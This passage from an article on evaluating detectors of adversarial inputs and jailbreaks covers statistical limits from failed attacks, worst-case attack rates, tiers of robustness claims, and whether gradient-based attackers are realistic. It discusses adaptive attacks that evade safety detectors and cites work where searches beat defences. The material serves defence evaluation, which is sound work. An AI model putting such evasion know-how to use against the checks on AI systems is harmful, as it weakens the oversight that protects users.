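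Comparing black-box and gradient attacks is less informative for randomized detectors. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that existing gradient-free attacks did poorly against randomized models, so the failure of such an attack against a detector that uses random transformations is weak evidence that the gradients are sound.

Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

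### What 200 failed attempts prove

Suppose a tester runs an attack on 200 inputs, and none of them evades the detector. If the attack's true evasion rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{200}$. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{200}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 1.5\%.$$

If an attack fails in all 200 independent attempts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it evades the detector at most 1.5% of the time. When no attempt succeeds, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

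| Attempts without an evasion | Upper limit on the evasion rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One evasion in 200 attempts would raise the limit from 1.5% to about 2.35%. The calculation assumes that the tester drew the 200 inputs independently from the population the claim is about and ran the whole attack once on each. Two hundred steps of one search, or 200 slight variations of one prompt, provide much less information.

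Even a rate of 1.5% may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. An attacker who runs the attack on 100 independent inputs would have about a 78% chance of getting at least one past the detector.

The limit also applies only to the attack that the tester ran. Write $e(a)$ for the evasion rate of attack $a$. An attacker who can choose any attack in a set $\mathcal{A}$ will pick the one with the highest rate, so the rate that matters for security is

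$$R=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} e(a).$$

The results of testing with attack $a_0$ put an upper limit on $e(a_0)$ but not on $R$, which is at least as large as $e(a_0)$ and could be much larger.

For example, a detector might flag an image if the top logit exceeds the next by more than 20, and accept everything else. An attack that maximizes confidence always produces a lead of 40, so it fails in all 200 trials. An attack that stops at a lead of 10 succeeds every time. Running the first attack a million times would reduce the upper limit on its evasion rate to 0.0003%, but $R$ would still be 100%.

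Adding attacks to the test helps only if one of them is close to the best available. Ten attacks with 200 attempts each give ten separate limits, none of which applies to an eleventh attack. A tester can generalize statistically from 200 randomly chosen inputs to similar inputs, but not from ten attacks to others, because attackers don't choose their methods at random from the tester's list.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

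The word "robust" can refer to claims of very different strength. The table lists four, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Detects listed attacks | Named attacks that work without the detector; true and false positive rates on new data at a fixed threshold | Any other attack, including a modified version of a listed one |
| Raises the cost of a named adaptive attack | An attack on the whole system, run until results level off; its cost with and without the detector | A cheaper attack |
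| Withstands independent adaptive testing within a stated budget | Outsiders with the full design and code; several kinds of attack; no unresolved warning signs | A better attack or a larger budget |
| Is certified | A proof, the set of changes it covers, and the share of inputs with a certificate | Changes outside the set, and attacks on inputs without a certificate |

*Beyond AUROC* makes the first claim honestly. It states that its attackers submit published jailbreaks without optimizing against the detector, and that adaptive evasion is outside its scope. Carlini and colleagues consider such tests a bare minimum that doesn't show how a detector will perform against later attacks. They add that Carlini and Wagner, whose 2017 study included zero-knowledge attacks, discourage others from citing it to justify testing only against such attacks.

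The dropout detector's result supports the second claim, since evading the detector on CIFAR-10 took about five times the usual distortion. Researchers could also measure the difficulty of evasion in queries or computing time, but the claim should name the attack, because a better one might evade the detector more easily.

The third claim needs a number as well as a budget. Yin and colleagues' per-class detectors kept 37% accuracy at 8/255, which is a meaningful result even though the team's own tests had found 55%. Carlini and colleagues say later papers should cite the lower figure in such cases. For a commercial chatbot, the claim also needs a date and a model version, because providers often update their models without saying so.

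Nasr and colleagues say that the most testing can do is fail to prove that a defence is broken. A certificate goes further, but a proof for one set of test images doesn't cover any others.

### Are perfect-knowledge attackers realistic?

Some security researchers object that these tests focus on attackers who hardly exist. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) cites abundant real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors. Attackers can't see these detectors' gradients, outsiders aren't meant to query them, and changing one feature of network traffic often affects others. The paper also cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to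 evade intrusion detection.

Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the best ones, which is much the same strategy as a gradient attack. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, human participants and an automated search both beat defences without using gradients. A gradient attack can therefore be a faster way to find weaknesses that a patient attacker might eventually find without gradients.

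Evidence about past attackers is also of limited use in predicting how they will respond to a new detector, because they have little reason to try harder tactics until a detector blocks the simple ones that work.

Testing the strongest attacker first is efficient. Carlini and Wagner point out that if an attacker with perfect knowledge fails, one with less knowledge will also fail. If the strong attack succeeds, a limited-knowledge test can then measure how much secrecy helps. Secrecy helped the dropout detector little on MNIST, where the attack, with 15% more distortion, fooled a separately trained network 98% of the time.

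The objection is more persuasive as an argument about priorities. A service that mostly receives jailbreaks copied from the internet can benefit from a detector that catches them, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Rando and colleagues accept that layered and partly secret safeguards have clearly protected users, but they worry that secrecy prevents outsiders from testing them properly. They distinguish progress against average attacks from progress against the worst case, and they see barely any of the latter.

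A developer who relies on the objection can still make the first of the four claims, but should then list only attacks that people really use. This could be a problem for a detector that succeeds mainly against optimized perturbations. If real attackers don't compute gradients, they seldom produce such inputs, and the detector has little to catch. *A No-Defense Defense* draws a similar conclusion for network intrusion detection, arguing that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient attacks outweigh the little protection they provide.
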